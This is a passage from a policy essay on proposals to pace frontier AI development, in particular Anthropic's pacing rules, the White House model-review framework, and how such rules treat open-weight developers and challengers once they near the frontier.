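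6 + 0.5t = t, so t = 12

The open developers would catch up in a year. But they learn partly from the leaders' published ideas and outputs, so they would probably slow down as well. If they kept three quarters of their former speed, catching up would take two years:

6 + 0.5t = 0.75t, so t = 24

If the gap were four months, the two results would be 8 and 16 months. Challengers therefore gain an advantage under these assumptions, but it depends on how much of their progress is their own.

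The effect on open developers also depends on the rest of Anthropic's programme. The strongest open developers in July 2026 were Chinese. The pacing rule itself would not restrict them, but stricter chip controls and a campaign against distillation are meant to slow them. An American startup that builds open models legally and buys its own chips would benefit from the combined measures, while Moonshot and DeepSeek might end up further behind than they are now.

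Amodei described pacing in more detail in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would get employee-like access to each frontier company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but companies would have to take enough time to make each model safe. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

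Amodei writes in the essay that a coordinated strategy would let frontier developers take time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. This is hard to reconcile with the post on X, because if challengers can go at full speed while the leaders slow down, the leaders lose some of that advantage. Perhaps he means only that companies that slow down together don't lose ground to one another, or perhaps the limits would eventually cover anyone close enough to threaten the leaders.

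*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a general pacing requirement, and speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over the work of improving AI. The speed limits could affect competition more than any limit on finished models. Slowing automated research would reduce an advantage that incumbents keep under a training cap, and it would barely affect a small open developer that doesn't have thousands of automated researchers.

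Challengers would still face some legal risk. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A developer below the federal threshold could therefore avoid mandatory tests but still face different state laws, or a lawsuit over a model it can no longer withdraw. A large company can insure against this more easily than a startup can.

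### Where power goes when weights are open

In his post, Amodei also gives his main reason for doubting the open-weight remedy. He thinks AI tends to concentrate power, with or without regulation, because of scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with more computing power. He thinks open weights help somewhat but mostly move power to whoever has the most chips, which he says is roughly the frontier companies, plus perhaps the hardware makers.

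Experience with Kimi K3 partly supports his argument, since most users have to rent the chips it needs, possibly from an investor in OpenAI or Anthropic. Scott makes a similar point from the political left, noting that Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which lead the markets for AI chips and cloud computing, all signed the open-weights letter.

However, a chip's owner has less power over its customers than a model's sole owner. Airbnb can move its customised Qwen model to another data centre, but a business built on Claude can move only to companies that Anthropic has licensed to offer it. Small open models also run on hardware that millions of people own. Amodei's argument is strongest for training and for running very large models, and much weaker for the everyday uses that account for most downloads.

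It also applies to his own proposals. If chips are the main source of power, limiting how fast the leaders improve their models doesn't take that source away from them. They could use the chips they save on training to serve more customers.

### The charge that such rules protect incumbents

When Anthropic refused to sign the open-weights letter, David Sacks and others accused it of using safety to defend its business. A rule that binds only the leading developers would in some ways serve that purpose poorly, since Anthropic would be among the first companies it restricted. Amodei also objects to the assumption that regulation always concentrates power. He compares fair institutions to courts, which can seem elitist but protect weak people better than mob justice does.

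Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, focuses on who writes the rules. He agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. The company was preparing to go public and had reported two profitable quarters in a row. A company that is ahead has an obvious interest in slowing the race, even if its concern is sincere, as Karpf is willing to grant.

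Compliance costs are a more concrete reason for suspicion. Scott warns that expensive tests, security and reporting can shut out universities and small developers, while the largest companies can afford them. Exempting weaker models avoids this problem only until a small developer makes a very good model, because the cost of testing depends mainly on the model rather than the developer's budget. A $1 million evaluation would have added almost a fifth to the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3, but almost nothing to the costs of a company spending a thousand times as much.

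Public funding for tests would largely solve this. The open-weights letter's signatories requested shared evaluation tools, a step in the same direction, but did not link the request to compulsory testing.

### The White House framework

The Trump administration tried a voluntary version of a rule that applies only to the most capable models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to let the government preview powerful new models before release, and officials finished a framework for these reviews in early August, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported. The reviews focus on cybersecurity.

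Officials went through the framework with staff from large technology companies on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that three people familiar with the policy then said it would cover the best products of developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and exempt open-weight models. The exemption did not depend on capability, but open models still trailed the best American closed ones at the time, so exempting open models differed little from exempting weaker ones.

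Officials had told companies that the reviews would not apply to American open-weight models. But by 13 August the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capability, according to a WIRED report summarised in PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). Amodei welcomed the reported approach of testing open models as they near the frontier, though he wanted to see the details.

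In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish its AI review framework. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration had shown the framework to selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition argued that secrecy helps the biggest companies while everyone else works without knowing what the framework says.

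The complaint about compliance costs is stronger when only some developers have read the framework. Those that have can plan their tests and release dates around it. An open developer needs the information even more, because it can't adjust weights after publishing them if officials object. If it doesn't know where "frontier-level" begins, it may delay a model that the government would never have wanted to review.

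CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. At the end of that month, six AI companies signed a separate voluntary agreement at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as an invitation for the companies to press ahead and police themselves. By November, Amodei was asking for legislation.

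The framework may affect open developers even though it is voluntary. Banks and other cautious customers could come to expect a government review before they buy. Exemption would then spare open developers a review, but they might lose business to closed models that have had one.

### When an open model reaches the line

The rules and proposals agree on leaving most weak open models alone. They differ a good deal on strong ones:

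| Rule or proposal | The line | Open model above the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Same duties as a closed model |
| Diffusion Rule (rescinded) | 10²⁶ FLOP or the best open model, whichever is higher | Exempt |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties for companies above $500 million in revenue | Same duties as a closed model |
| White House framework, first reports | The best products of leading developers | Exempt |
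| White House framework, later reports | Frontier-level capability | Voluntary review |
| Anthropic's testing proposal | "Sufficiently capable" | Mandatory tests |

A leaders-only limit eventually stops working if the law exempts open models however capable they are. In the calculation above, open developers working at full speed catch up after a year. They could then overtake the closed companies, still exempt from the limit and releasing weights that nobody can recall. A government that had slowed the frontier for safety would be very unlikely to accept this, which is presumably why the White House reconsidered its exemption within days.

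If the law also covers challengers once they catch up, it helps them reach the leaders but then stops them from overtaking. They would still be better off, because they would compete with companies that have similar models instead of better ones. But the incumbents would keep their customers, chips and data, and challengers could no longer win customers by having a clearly better model. Amodei's claim that slowing the leaders helps challengers is therefore most plausible for the period before the challengers catch up.

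Applying the same test to open and closed models would also stop more open releases than closed ones. A closed model that fails a hacking test might still be sold with filters and monitoring, while an open model has to pass without them. The evidence on misuse gives good reason for this difference, but calling the rule neutral would hide its effect on competition.

Some pacing proposals would be harder still on open models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours a maximum level of risk, checked by outside assessors, such as 1 per cent existential risk per month. A developer can withdraw a closed model if its estimated risk rises, but for an open model the assessors would have to predict the risk in every later month, including from modifications that nobody has invented yet. Few near-frontier models could pass such a test with confidence. Astral Codex Ten describes such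 results as collateral damage, because the people who propose policies incompatible with open weights mostly have another aim.

If a threshold moves with the frontier, developers can avoid it by delaying release. Suppose the law required tests for any model less than three months behind the best closed one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind at its release by Raschka's count, could have avoided the tests if Moonshot had waited about four weeks. A delay that short might be acceptable in exchange for openness, and it would give defenders some time. But the model would be just as dangerous after the wait, so a moving threshold can't replace a fixed standard for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons.

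What an open developer may do at the threshold also depends on who has the burden of proof. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only if evidence meeting a minimum standard of confidence shows that the risk is unacceptable and that no less burdensome measure would reduce it. Özcan and colleagues also want to let developers share more capable models, but under suitable conditions and with limits where there are credible threats of misuse. The two approaches differ most when the evidence is poor. In biology, for example, nobody can safely run the decisive experiment, so the first approach would probably allow a release that the second would hold back.

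All of this assumes that the rule applies to the developer. Anthropic accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate because it too has reason to fear biological weapons. Until testing is global, an American rule could delay an American open model near the threshold while an equally capable Chinese one appears on Hugging Face. American businesses could build on the Chinese model the same day, and the rule would have slowed the American open developers challenging the incumbents.
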